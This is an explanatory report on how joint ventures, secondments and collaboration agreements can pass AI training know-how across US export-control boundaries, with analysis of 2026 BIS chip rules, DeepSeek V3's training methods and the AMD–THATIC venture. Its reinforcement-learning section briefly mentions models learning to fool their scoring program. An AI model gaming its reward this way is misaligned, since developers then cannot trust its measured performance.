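# Joint ventures and secondments as channels for transferring AI training know-how across export-control boundaries

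## What is training know-how, and why can it cross a border that chips cannot?

Export controls are laws that require government permission before certain goods, software, technology or help go to a foreign country or person. In artificial intelligence, the United States has applied them mainly to the specialised chips that companies use to train and run large models. A company that wants to ship servers full of Nvidia H200 chips from California to a data centre in Shanghai needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS is the Commerce Department agency that runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exports of civilian items that also have military uses. Without shipping anything, an engineer in California can join a video call with the data centre's staff and explain how to get more training done on the chips they already have. Whether the call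 needs a licence depends on exactly what the engineer reveals, and in many cases it probably does not.

The engineer passes on training know-how, which is the knowledge needed to train a capable AI model efficiently, whether written down or held only by experienced staff. It matters to export control because it can stand in for hardware. Suppose the data centre has 1,000 chips and its training software achieves 30 per cent of the arithmetic they could do in theory. If the engineer's advice raises that figure to 45 per cent, the centre trains as fast as it would have with 1,500 chips before the call, and the extra 500 chips would have needed a licence. The chairman of a US House committee has alleged that Nvidia's engineers gave help of this general kind to the Chinese model developer DeepSeek.

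### The channels and what moves through them

A joint venture is a business owned and run by two or more firms that contribute money, technology or staff. For example, an American model developer and a telecommunications group in another country might set up a company to train a model in the local language. The developer would provide code and staff, the telecoms group would provide money and a data centre, and both would have seats on the board.

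Instead of forming a new company, the partners could sign a technical collaboration agreement, under which firms develop technology together or one helps the other. The American developer might, for example, promise to debug the group's training code for two years in return for a fee. Either arrangement can include a secondment, in which an employee temporarily works inside another organisation while still employed by their own. For example, an engineer from the American developer could spend a year at the group's data centre, working alongside its training team while staying on the developer's payroll.

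Some of what the group gains this way consists of training artefacts, the files a team uses or produces in training. They include weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that make up the finished model), checkpoints (copies of the weights saved partway through), configuration files, logs, data recipes and code. The telecoms group could use the log of an earlier training run, for instance, to see where the run became unstable and which setting the American team changed in response.

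The rest is tacit knowledge, skill that people acquire by practice and cannot fully write down. For example, an experienced engineer might see the model's error jump nine days into a run and judge that it will settle without a restart. The log records the jump but not why the engineer left the run alone, which the engineer might struggle to explain.

If the telecoms group were a restricted party, the partners would face different rules. A restricted party is a company, body or person to whom a government bans exports, or requires a licence for them, because of who they are, where they are or what they do. The best-known US list of such parties is the Entity List, which names foreign parties that exporters need a licence to send items under the EAR. BIS added the Chinese model developer Zhipu in January 2025. Even then, the listing restricts an engineer's advice only if it contains technology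 or source code that the EAR covers.

Chips suit export control because few firms can make the best ones, they can be counted, and each can be in only one data centre at a time. A file can be copied in seconds, leaving the original in place. People who learn a skill take it home with them and can use it on the next generation of hardware too, though some of it will need adapting. Know-how is still little use to a team with no chips, so controlling hardware also limits what the team can do with the skill, which is a fair argument for starting with hardware. That argument is weaker once the recipient has many chips, because better methods then raise the output of all of them.

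### What a control attaches to

A government can base an export control on the item, the destination, the user, the use or the assistance given, and most rules combine several of these.

The EAR control chips by item, listing them by performance, so a chip above a set speed needs a licence for certain destinations regardless of its product name. Control by destination can also be combined with control by user. On 10 July 2026 BIS moved the United Arab Emirates into a more favoured group of destinations but tied access to advanced chips to approval of the particular companies receiving them, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026).

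Export controls based on the user can follow a company abroad. Since November 2023, a firm headquartered in China has needed a licence for advanced chips even for a subsidiary in a third country. The requirement applies to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. BIS restated it in May 2026 in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

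Ownership is the part of user control that matters most for joint ventures, and the rules on it are unsettled. In September 2025 BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which would extend Entity List restrictions to any foreign company in which listed parties together own 50 per cent or more, directly or indirectly, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier. An equal joint venture with one listed partner would therefore be restricted too. BIS suspended the rule for a year in November 2025, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027. Until then, a partner's listing does not automatically apply to a joint venture that is a separate legal entity.

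Controls by use depend on what the buyer will do with the item. Military work is the classic case, and since November 2026 running a data centre for certain foreign customers has been another. Controls on assistance come closest to covering an engineer on a video call, since they can apply to instruction, training or consulting with no goods involved. South Korea's law on strategic technology is partly of this kind. ChangHee Kim, in *Redefining National Security Governance through Access and Compute* (2026), describes it as built around acts of providing, transmitting and teaching technology.

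Kim, a trade-compliance specialist, traces the emphasis on hardware to the Cold War, when Western governments coordinated their controls on the assumption that strategic technology crosses borders physically, as equipment and technical documents. US AI policy has also focused on hardware. Since October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has repeatedly widened its controls on advanced chips and the machines that make them, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) recounts. BIS tried to control more than hardware in January 2025, when its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added a control on the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. Four months later, BIS announced that it would not enforce the framework, and it never did.

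### The chip rules in December 2026

Two rules from 2026 largely determine the current export controls. The earlier one loosened them. The law firm Pillsbury reports that on 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of the H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X to China in exchange for a 25 per cent fee to the US government. BIS changed its licensing policy to match on 15 January 2026, in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The text of the rule does not include the fee. Exporters still have to apply for a licence, but officials now weigh each application on its merits instead of starting from a presumption of denial.

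To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and transfer less than 6,500 gigabytes a second to and from its memory. TPP is roughly the number of trillions of operations a chip can do each second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H200 scores about 15,800. The exporter must also show that sales to China will not delay American orders, and that the total computing power of the product sent to China and Macau is no more than half of what American customers have received. An independent laboratory headquartered in the United States must test samples from each shipment before it leaves.

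Some of the conditions require the exporter to describe how the recipient will screen its customers, and to name any intended remote users who are in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or who have parent companies there. The easier review applies only to exports from the United States to users in China and Macau, so a Chinese company that wants the same H200s for a data centre in a third country still faces a presumption of denial.

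The rule of November 2026 tightened the controls, and it dealt with renting. BIS had concluded in an advisory opinion of January 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the EAR. As Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) points out, US export controls therefore did not stop a data centre from giving remote access to customers in places where the chips themselves would have needed a licence. BIS described its aim, in its press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), as bringing the treatment of remote access into line with existing controls on physical shipment. ("Super Intelligence" is the term that a 2026 executive order substituted for "artificial intelligence" in US government documents.)

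The Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies a significant volume of computing to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total, or about 760 H200s. Morrison Foerster adds that the total includes all data centres that share their workloads over a network, so an operator cannot stay under the threshold by spreading one customer over several linked sites.

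An operator that bought its chips for European customers also needs a licence if it later rents more than the threshold to a Chinese company, even though no chip has moved. Operators that already had such customers when the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which pick products for online shoppers or posts for social media users, because it judged that they do not pose the same threat to national security.

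The same rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees an unusually high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt in those five countries if the exporter files reports. BIS also made it harder for chip designers in certain countries to show that a product made for them by a foreign factory falls outside the controls. It formally withdrew the January 2025 framework, including the entry for model weights.

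The November measure is an interim final rule, so it already applies even though the public can comment on it until 19 January 2027. It does not appear to have been amended by early December 2026. The threshold is an obvious candidate for amendment, since Morrison Foerster singles it out as a point companies should consider commenting on. The firm's lawyers also think several of BIS's statements about the legal status of earlier data centres that served Chinese customers are contestable.

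### Advice with no chip attached

If the data centre in Shanghai holds its chips lawfully, or bought them from the Chinese manufacturer Huawei, neither of the 2026 rules applies to the video call. Nobody exports or transfers a chip during the call, and no data centre abroad supplies computing. The same is true of a data recipe sent by email, or a year's secondment in which the engineer works only on the host's own machines.

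The November rule covers software and technology associated with the listed chips. That phrase concerns information about the chips themselves, but much of what a training team knows is about other things, such as how to mix data or when to abandon a run. How much of the engineer's advice falls under the EAR depends on older provisions about "release", which means revealing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person through inspection or spoken or written exchange.

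With the 2025 entry gone, model weights no longer have a US control of their own, but BIS included a condition on them in its H200 rule. If the Chinese recipient rents out computing, the exporter must verify that neither the recipient nor its customers will pass weights trained on those chips to anyone not named in the licence application, unless BIS agrees. The condition would not apply to the same model trained on Huawei's hardware, and it does not cover what the staff learned while training the model on either kind of chip.

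Kim would shift the whole system from hardware to a "compute quota", a limit on the total computing a company may use over time. Kim compares an organisation that runs 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips for two days as an experiment with one that runs an identical set almost every day for six months to train large models, and ends up with a very different capability from the same hardware. Kim wrote before the November rule, which answers part of the complaint by covering remote use. But the rule's threshold measures how much computing power a customer can call on, not how long the customer uses it.

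A quota would fix that but would still miss an engineer's know-how, because it counts only the computing used, and know-how changes how much capability each unit of computing produces. Kim concedes something close to this, listing engineering expertise and organisational learning among the things that determine AI capability. Kim also accepts that where talent and organisational capacity are the scarce resource, limits on computing need to be combined with other instruments.

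## What does an experienced training team know, and how much computing power is that worth?

Following one training run from start to finish is the easiest way to see what engineers contribute. DeepSeek described an unusually large part of one in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and also released the finished weights. Its engineers trained the V3 model in a little under two months on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower links between chips. Another team can learn a good deal from the report, but would have to learn the rest by trial and error or from someone who already knows it.

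### A training run from data to evaluation

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a large body of text. DeepSeek's team used 14.8 trillion tokens. Compared with their previous model, they raised the share of mathematics and programming, covered more languages besides English and Chinese, and reduced repetition. They do not give the proportions, which another team would need to rebuild the dataset. Teams usually choose the proportions by training small models on different mixtures and comparing the results.

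The missing data proportions may be worth more than many of the published equations. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of public model designs and public datasets, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. Better data cut the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12, while better designs and settings cut it by a factor of 3.7. *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (2026) argues that AI companies have little "secret sauce", because models with downloadable weights are not far behind closed ones, and doubts that secret data mixes are very important. Patel and Han have better evidence that data work matters, but all their datasets were public, so their experiments cannot settle how much the secret data work adds.

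The team must also choose settings such as the learning rate, which determines how far each training step moves the weights. A full run is too expensive to repeat many times, so teams test settings on small models and extrapolate. DeepSeek's engineers report that their final schedule raises the learning rate to 0.00022 over the first 2,000 steps, holds it there until the model has been trained on 10 trillion tokens, and then lowers it to a tenth of its peak. Anyone can copy this schedule, but it suits a model of this size and design trained on this data. The engineers do not list the schedules they tried and rejected.

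DeepSeek does publish some of its comparisons, and these show how much judgement the work takes. V3 has 671 billion parameters (also called weights), but each token passes through only 37 billion of them, because the model sends it to a few specialised sub-networks called experts. To test a new way of balancing the load between experts, the team trained two pairs of smaller models. In the larger pair, the new method raised the score on a programming test from 40.2 to 46.3 but lowered the score on a general-knowledge test from 68.3 to 67.2. The team had to decide that the gain mattered more than the loss. The four runs took 5 to 6 per cent as much arithmetic as the final run, and a partner who learns the result from DeepSeek's engineers does not have to repeat them.

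Small tests can also mislead. Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many methods help little or even do harm at small scale, but become more useful as runs grow. A team that has only trained small models might discard such a method, while an engineer who has seen it work in a large run would keep it.

V3 is far too big for one chip, so the engineers had to divide the work. They split the layers into 16 stages and passed batches of text along them like an assembly line, and they spread the experts in each layer over 64 chips. The resulting traffic between chips would have taken about as long as the calculations, so they devised a schedule called DualPipe, in which the chips exchange data for one batch while calculating another. They also sent each token to no more than four servers, because the links inside a server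 carry about three times as much data as the links between servers.

DeepSeek published the schedule and a formula for the idle time that remains. The tuning is harder to copy. DeepSeek's engineers manually adjusted how many of each chip's 132 processing units handled communication, settling on 20, and wrote low-level instructions to suit their own network. A team with a different cluster has to redo much of this work. A chip maker's engineers are especially useful for it, as Nvidia's allegedly were to DeepSeek.

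Chips calculate faster but less accurately when they store each number in fewer bits. The usual format for training was BF16, which uses 16 bits. DeepSeek did most of V3's heavy arithmetic in FP8, which uses 8 bits and in theory doubles the speed. Its engineers found that the H800 keeps only about 14 bits of precision when it adds up FP8 results, which caused errors of nearly 2 per cent in one trial. To correct this, they moved the running total to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 elements. They also kept several sensitive parts of the model in higher precision.

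In trial runs, FP8 training kept the loss (the model's prediction error) within 0.25 per cent of what BF16 gave. The engineers also report that training became unstable when they scaled the model's intermediate values in square blocks. If they trained a BF16 model alongside each FP8 one, their trials probably took about 8 per cent as much arithmetic as the final run. Readers of the report get the results without running the trials, so publication has replaced more trial and error in low-precision arithmetic than in any other part of the run.

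Recovery from failures is at the other extreme. Chips break down during long runs, and the training loss sometimes jumps without an obvious cause. The team can wait, or it can go back to a checkpoint and perhaps skip some data or lower the learning rate. DeepSeek's engineers had no irrecoverable jumps and never had to go back, so their report can't replace an experienced engineer's judgement about when to wait. On a cluster of this size, a mistaken restart that loses a day's work wastes about 49,000 chip-hours, or $98,000 at DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

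At the end of this stage, called pretraining, the model can continue a text but is not yet much of an assistant. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that reinforcement learning then teaches it to solve science problems and write code, among other things. In DeepSeek's version, the model answers the same question several times and gets a score for each answer. For many mathematics problems, a program can check the answer automatically. Training then makes each answer more or less likely according to its advantage:

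advantage = (score − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose the model answers a question four times and is right once, scoring 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others. The right answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, so the model becomes more likely to answer correctly. If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question.

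The formula is public, but a team still needs questions that the model gets right some of the time, and has to replace them as the model improves. It also has to notice when the model has learned to fool the scoring program. People learn to do both mostly by running the process. The process can take little computation. V3's post-training, which included reinforcement learning, took 5,000 of the 2.788 million chip-hours, though DeepSeek's count leaves out the experiments that came before.

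Throughout training, the team has to know whether the model is getting better. Public benchmarks help, but their questions can leak into the training data, so developers also keep private tests. OpenAI measures the loss of its models on text from its own codebase (Cotra and Denain, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). DeepSeek treats two models as equal if their scores are within 0.3 points, and found that an older model's scores shifted slightly after a change in its testing software. A newcomer with the same list of tests would not know which small differences to ignore.

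### What the files are worth without the people

A partner may receive some of a team's files without any advice. The table ranks the main files by how much capability a competent recipient could gain from each alone. The ranking is a judgement based on what each file allows the recipient to do, since nobody appears to have measured the gains.

| Artefact | What it allows by itself | What the recipient still lacks |
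|---|---|---|
| Finished weights | Running and adapting the model immediately | The ability to build the next one |
| Late checkpoint | Finishing the run for a fraction of its cost | The remaining data and settings |
| Prepared data, including scored questions for reinforcement learning | Training a good model with one's own methods | Chips, code and settings |
| Training code and configuration files | Efficient training on a similar cluster | Data, and adjustments for different hardware |
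| Data recipe | Rebuilding a similar dataset | The raw text and the work of processing it |
| Logs of a successful run | Checking one's own run against a healthy one | Most of what produced the run |
| Logs of failed runs | Avoiding some dead ends | Nearly everything needed to train |

The ranking would be different for a recipient that wants to build its own models for years. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, contrasts stolen weights, which an adversary can use at once, with stolen methods, which it can apply to several generations of models. Its example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's preferences between answers to guide training. An adversary that had obtained the technique before its publication would not have gained a model to deploy, but it could have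 improved every language model it trained afterwards. If it lacked enough chips, data and engineers of its own, it could still have sold the technique to someone who had them.

Open release also changes the order. Anyone can download V3's weights, so a company that partnered with DeepSeek would gain nothing from receiving them. It would be much more interested in the data recipe and the records of failed experiments, which are near the bottom of the table.

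### Converting know-how into chips

The amount of arithmetic that a cluster contributes to a training run is

useful computation = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is what the chip could do in theory, and utilisation is the share of it that goes into training the model. To compare two teams with different methods, multiply by algorithmic efficiency, which measures how far each team's methods make an operation go:

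effective computation = useful computation × algorithmic efficiency

Chip controls limit the number of chips and their peak speed, while know-how affects how much useful training a team gets from them. Recovering well from failures saves time, while dividing the work well across chips and using low-precision arithmetic raise utilisation. Better data, training settings and reinforcement learning mostly raise algorithmic efficiency.

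DeepSeek reports enough to work out V3's utilisation. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to correct the weights. Pretraining therefore took

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

The team used 2.664 million chip-hours for this, or about 9.6 billion chip-seconds. Dividing the total number of operations by the chip-seconds gives roughly 340 teraFLOP/s (trillion operations a second) per chip. An H800 has a theoretical peak of about 990 teraFLOP/s in BF16, so utilisation was about 35 per cent.

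The 35 per cent figure allows comparison with teams that train in BF16, but V3's engineers did most of the arithmetic in FP8, where the chip's peak is twice as high. Measured against that peak, utilisation was about 17 per cent. Both percentages are slightly too low, because the rule of six operations leaves out some of the work of comparing tokens with one another.

A hypothetical, less experienced team that reached 25 per cent of the BF16 peak on the same cluster would need 40 per cent more chips (35 ÷ 25 = 1.4) to finish in the same time, about 2,870 instead of 2,048. If it could not get them, the run would take 76 days instead of 54 and use about 1.07 million more chip-hours, which would cost $2.1 million at DeepSeek's assumed price. An adviser who raised the team's utilisation to 35 per cent would therefore be worth about 820 H800s. For an owner of 100,000 chips, the same improvement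 would be worth another 40,000.

Improvements in algorithmic efficiency multiply this gain. If the adviser also brought a data recipe that halved the computation needed to reach a given level of capability, again a hypothetical figure, the 2,048 chips would be equivalent to about 5,700 chips using the old methods.

These sums cover a single run, but a team that already knows the methods also avoids the experiments needed to discover them. DeepSeek's estimate of $5.6 million for V3 excludes all earlier research and testing. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models the rate of software progress as proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 multiplied by research computing to the power 0.45. In that model, a team with the same staff as its rival but a tenth of the computing for experiments would improve its methods about 35 per cent as fast.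 A company short of chips therefore has more to gain from being taught methods that already work.

### How quickly methods improve

The value of a transferred method also depends on how soon the recipient would have caught up without it. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the average pace of improvement. They began by placing 179 models on a single scale of capability, using scores from 38 benchmarks. They then assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training computation F as follows:

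C = k log F + b

Here k measures how much extra computation helps, and b measures the quality of the methods, including the data. Models from one family, such as Meta's Llama 2, share the same methods but differ in how much computation went into them, so comparing them gives an estimate of k. The estimates averaged 0.168 across three Llama families. Among the most capable models of each period, b rose by 0.297 a year. The exponential of 0.297 ÷ 0.168 is about 6, so each year, reaching a given capability took about a sixth as much computation as the year before.

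The estimate is very uncertain, mainly because the Llama families give different values of k. Llama 2 implies a fourfold improvement a year and Llama 3.1 a twentyfold one, and the full range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold. The researchers also had to assume that a better method saves the same proportion of computation in small runs as in large ones, an assumption that Davidson's argument contradicts. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use an older estimate of about threefold a year, based on language models from 2012 to 2023.

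Patel and Han's results suggest an even slower pace. Multiplying their factors of 12 and 3.7 gives a 44-fold improvement over six years, or slightly less than twofold a year. But their largest runs used about 330,000 times less computation than V3, and they tested only pretraining with public methods. If the best methods are secret or work only at scale, their experiments would have missed much of the improvement.

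Evidence from inside the companies suggests faster progress, though it is hard to turn into a rate. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in model capabilities to algorithmic progress, but still calls computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research. According to the Chinese outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. That limit is about 30 times V3's total, and McCandlish said many of the models were far below it.

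According to Cotra and Denain, OpenAI's figures show that its models' loss on the company's private test text has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Larger training runs and better methods both lower the loss, so the curve alone does not show how much of the faster decline is due to know-how.

If we know how fast training methods improve, we can convert a saving in computation into time. A technique that halves the computation needed is worth a little under five months of average progress if methods improve sixfold a year, and between seven and eight months if they improve threefold. A recipient gets this head start unless the technique becomes known sooner by another route.

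### How long the advantage lasts

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that some methods give an advantage for only weeks and others possibly for years. They say the advantage can end because a better method replaces the old one or because somebody else independently discovers the same method. They do not estimate how common each is, and there seems to be no good survey of how long training secrets have lasted.

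Publication can end an advantage within months. DeepSeek described DualPipe in December 2024, and by March 2025 *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) cited an improved version by other researchers. Published methods can also spread to competing hardware. In June 2025, *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) used DeepSeek's techniques for running its models on Nvidia chips as a reference for running them on Huawei's. That paper is about running finished models, and training methods may be harder to adapt to other chips.

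Some improvements are public from the start, so teams can learn about them without forming a joint venture. In the nanoGPT speedrun, an open contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, participants post what they changed. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes how Muon, a new method of updating the weights, cut the contest's training time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes in October 2024. A team using the old method would have needed 26 per cent more computing power to match the new time.

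The leading companies still think they have methods worth hiding. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR's evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Companies have commercial reasons to be cautious, so this secrecy is weak evidence of how much the information would help a competitor, but it does count against the view that hardly anything useful remains secret.

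AI models might eventually make independent discovery much faster. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of this that the research group Epoch AI ran in October 2026. Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. That method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its previous mistakes. After experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of chip time, the best attempt achieved 15 per cent of the human method's improvement.

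Two newer models with prior knowledge of the method did better but still did not fully solve the task. This is consistent with the idea that a public technique can still be hard to reproduce, though the models' weaknesses could also explain the result. The test covered only one method, and a rival laboratory would have experienced researchers working alongside its models. AI has already contributed to smaller improvements, including four recent ones in the nanoGPT contest. For now, a company with a good unpublished training method probably faces a greater risk from its rivals' researchers than from their models working alone.

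A competitor can also copy a model's results without learning the method, through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. DeepSeek did this with two of its own models, R1 and V3. It had a version of R1, its reasoning model, answer mathematics, programming and logic problems, used those answers to train specialist models, and kept the specialists' best answers as training data for V3. It took these extra steps because R1's answers were accurate but often too long and badly formatted.

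Doing this to another company's model requires only access to its answers. Anthropic has alleged that three Chinese laboratories used about 24,000 unauthorised accounts to hold 16 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose (Iris 2026, *You Can't Keep a Secret That Answers Questions*). If the allegation is true, they may have gained some of the benefit of Anthropic's reinforcement learning without hiring or consulting anyone who had worked on it.

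Distillation is a poor substitute for other kinds of know-how. Claude's answers to ordinary questions do not show how Anthropic's engineers divide a run across thousands of chips, or what they do when the loss jumps. A laboratory that distils successfully still has to pretrain a strong model or start from somebody else's open weights. If it pretrains its own model, distillation will not improve its chip utilisation. Skill in running a large cluster is therefore likely to stay useful to a partner for longer than skill in training a model to give a particular kind of answer, which anyone with enough accounts can try to copy.

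## How do joint ventures and collaboration agreements pass on training know-how?

A company that wants to learn how another runs a large cluster must agree with it on who will teach what to whom, for how long, and who will own the results. This agreement may or may not create a new company. Jiang, Keller and colleagues (2018), in *International Joint Ventures and Internal Technology Transfer vs. External Technology Spillovers*, distinguish two kinds of joint venture in China. In an equity venture the partners hold shares in a separate firm, while in a contractual one they negotiate how to split profits and control and need not set up a firm. Both kinds, and plain collaboration agreements, can contain much the same promises about technology, so the clauses are a better guide to what know-how will move than the type of deal.

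### The parts of a deal that carry knowledge

The American developer and the foreign telecommunications group that want to train a model in the group's language would probably start their contract with a technology licence, which permits the group to use the developer's training code. A licence for compiled software would let the group run the developer's system without seeing how it works, while access to the source code would let its engineers read how the system divides a model across chips and rewrite that part for their own network. The developer can also restrict the licence to one purpose, one country or one version of the code.

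In a joint venture, one partner often contributes technology instead of cash. Foreign carmakers in China commonly contributed existing car models and know-how in return for their shares, while their Chinese partners provided money and factories, according to the working paper *Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillover, and Industrial Quality Upgrades* (Bai, Barwick and colleagues, 2023). In 2003, Huawei and the American network-equipment company 3Com set up a venture with the right to use 3Com's internet technology, as Jiang and colleagues recount.

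Support duties require the developer to help the group use what it has licensed. The developer might promise 500 hours of engineers' time, or an answer within four hours when a training run fails. Much of the tacit knowledge passes through this support, because the group's staff can ask why an engineer would restart one run and leave another alone. Support is also the hardest part to limit in advance, because nobody knows which problems will come up. Lawyers therefore tend to write something like "reasonable assistance", which could cover fixing an installation error or redesigning the whole run.

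Under joint development, the group's staff take part in training decisions. They hear which data mixtures the team tried, and why it accepted a worse score on one test to get a better one on another. But if the partners divide the work so that the group only collects text and writes test questions while the developer does all the training in California, the group gets a good dataset and a finished model but learns little about training.

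Partners who write code together usually keep it in a shared repository, which records each change, who made it and often why. They may keep experiment logs in a second store. An engineer with access can read through years of abandoned attempts. Records of failures are of little use on their own, but much more useful when the people who made the mistakes can explain them. An account that the developer opens for one debugging job may also give access to far more than the job needs.

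Contracts normally separate what each side brought to the deal from what the two create during it. The group might own its improvements to the developer's code, or it might have to license them back to the developer (a grant-back). Know-how then flows in both directions, so the export laws of both countries may apply.

When the deal ends, the contract can require the group to delete the files and stop using the code, or it can let the group keep both. Support stops in either case. The staff keep what they have learned, and some technology contracts include a residuals clause, which explicitly allows people to keep using whatever they remember without consulting documents. Even without such a clause, the developer would struggle to prove that an engineer's choice of learning rate came from a conversation two years earlier.

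### AMD and THATIC

The closest well-documented precedent is in chip design. In February 2016 AMD, an American chip company that was short of money, formed joint ventures in China with Tianjin Haiguang Advanced Technology Investment (THATIC), whose backers included the supercomputer maker Sugon and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. AMD agreed to license its designs for x86 processors, the type found in most servers and personal computers, for $293 million plus royalties, according to TechNode's *AMD claims no wrongdoing in passing US chip tech to China* (2019).

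AMD and its Chinese partner, THATIC, had two operating companies. AMD owned 51 per cent of Haiguang Microelectronics (HMC) and THATIC 49 per cent. In the other, Chengdu Haiguang Integrated Circuit Design, AMD owned 30 per cent and THATIC 70 per cent, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Will Add AMD's China Joint Venture to Entity List*. This second company, which THATIC therefore controlled, designed the server chips and used the name Hygon. THATIC has since renamed itself Hygon Information Technology, so the name now covers the whole group.

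Accounts differ on how much design detail the venture received under the licence. Tom's Hardware's *AMD Not Conducting Further Technology Transfers of x86 IP to China JV* (2019) at first reported that the venture had access to the register-transfer-level description of AMD's Zen design, roughly the source code of a processor. AMD then told the publication that it had not transferred this description, though the venture could modify some parts of the design for the Chinese market. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said that the licence covered a single generation of technology and that the venture did most of the work.

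The first processors, called Dhyana, went into production in 2018. *China Begins Domestic Production of AMD Server CPUs* (Feldman, 2018) reports that they were almost identical to AMD's EPYC server chips, differing only in an internal vendor name and a model-family number, and that the contract allowed their sale only inside China. Tom's Hardware describes a more substantial change, the addition of encryption functions that met Chinese government requirements. The similarity is good evidence that AMD's design reached China, but much weaker evidence that Hygon's engineers could have produced such a design themselves.

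After *The Wall Street Journal* criticised the deal in June 2019, AMD said that it had briefed the Defense and Commerce departments from 2015 onwards and that no agency had objected. The Commerce Department had told it that the technology was not restricted, AMD said in a statement reprinted in Tom's Hardware's *AMD Fires Back at China Chip Accusations in Strongly Worded Statement*. AMD also said that it had put protections in place to stop the venture from using its designs to develop later generations. The *Journal* had reported that Pentagon officials wanted a national-security review of the investment, but the Treasury agreed with AMD that the deal fell outside the review's scope. According to TechNode, the *Journal* also reported that AMD had removed features, such as encryption, that would have brought the designs under export control. AMD's statement did not address the removal of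 these features.

On 24 June 2019 the US government put Sugon, THATIC and both operating companies on the Entity List. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019) cites Sugon's public acknowledgement that its computers had military users. Any application for a licence to supply the companies would face a presumption of denial. AMD said it stopped transferring technology to them. By the end of March, AMD had already received $286 million in licensing revenue, according to figures published by Tom's Hardware. That is close to the full $293 million, so AMD had probably delivered most of what it had promised.

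BIS also described Sugon as THATIC's majority owner, but THATIC's own figures differ. Hygon's *首次公开发行股票科创板上市公告书* (2022), the notice for its stock-market listing, gives Sugon's stake at the time as 36.44 per cent and states that no shareholder controlled the company. The difference would matter under the suspended Affiliates Rule, which has a 50 per cent ownership threshold. On Hygon's figures, listing Sugon alone would not have restricted THATIC. Listing THATIC would have restricted the design company, in which it held 70 per cent, but not HMC, in which it held 49 per cent. BIS avoided the problem by naming all four companies.

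Hygon told investors in its notice that AMD had provided both a licence and technical support, and that the support ended after the Entity List action. The licence continued, and in August 2022 Hygon was still using AMD's technology and said nothing had yet restricted it from doing so. Under a grant-back, AMD has rights to the intellectual property that Hygon derives from the licensed designs. Hygon thought AMD was unlikely to use these rights because the two companies' designs had diverged, but it warned that cross-licensing makes secrets harder to protect.

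Technical support seems to have made up much of Hygon's early spending. In 2018, 84.5 per cent of its purchases came from related parties, mainly for technical support, according to its draft prospectus, *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市招股说明书*. The share fell to about 14 per cent in 2019 and rose to about 20 per cent in 2020. AMD, a part-owner of both subsidiaries, may have supplied much of the help at first. It is very unlikely to have supplied what Hygon bought in 2020, so other related parties probably gave technical support too. The figures therefore do not measure AMD's contribution alone.

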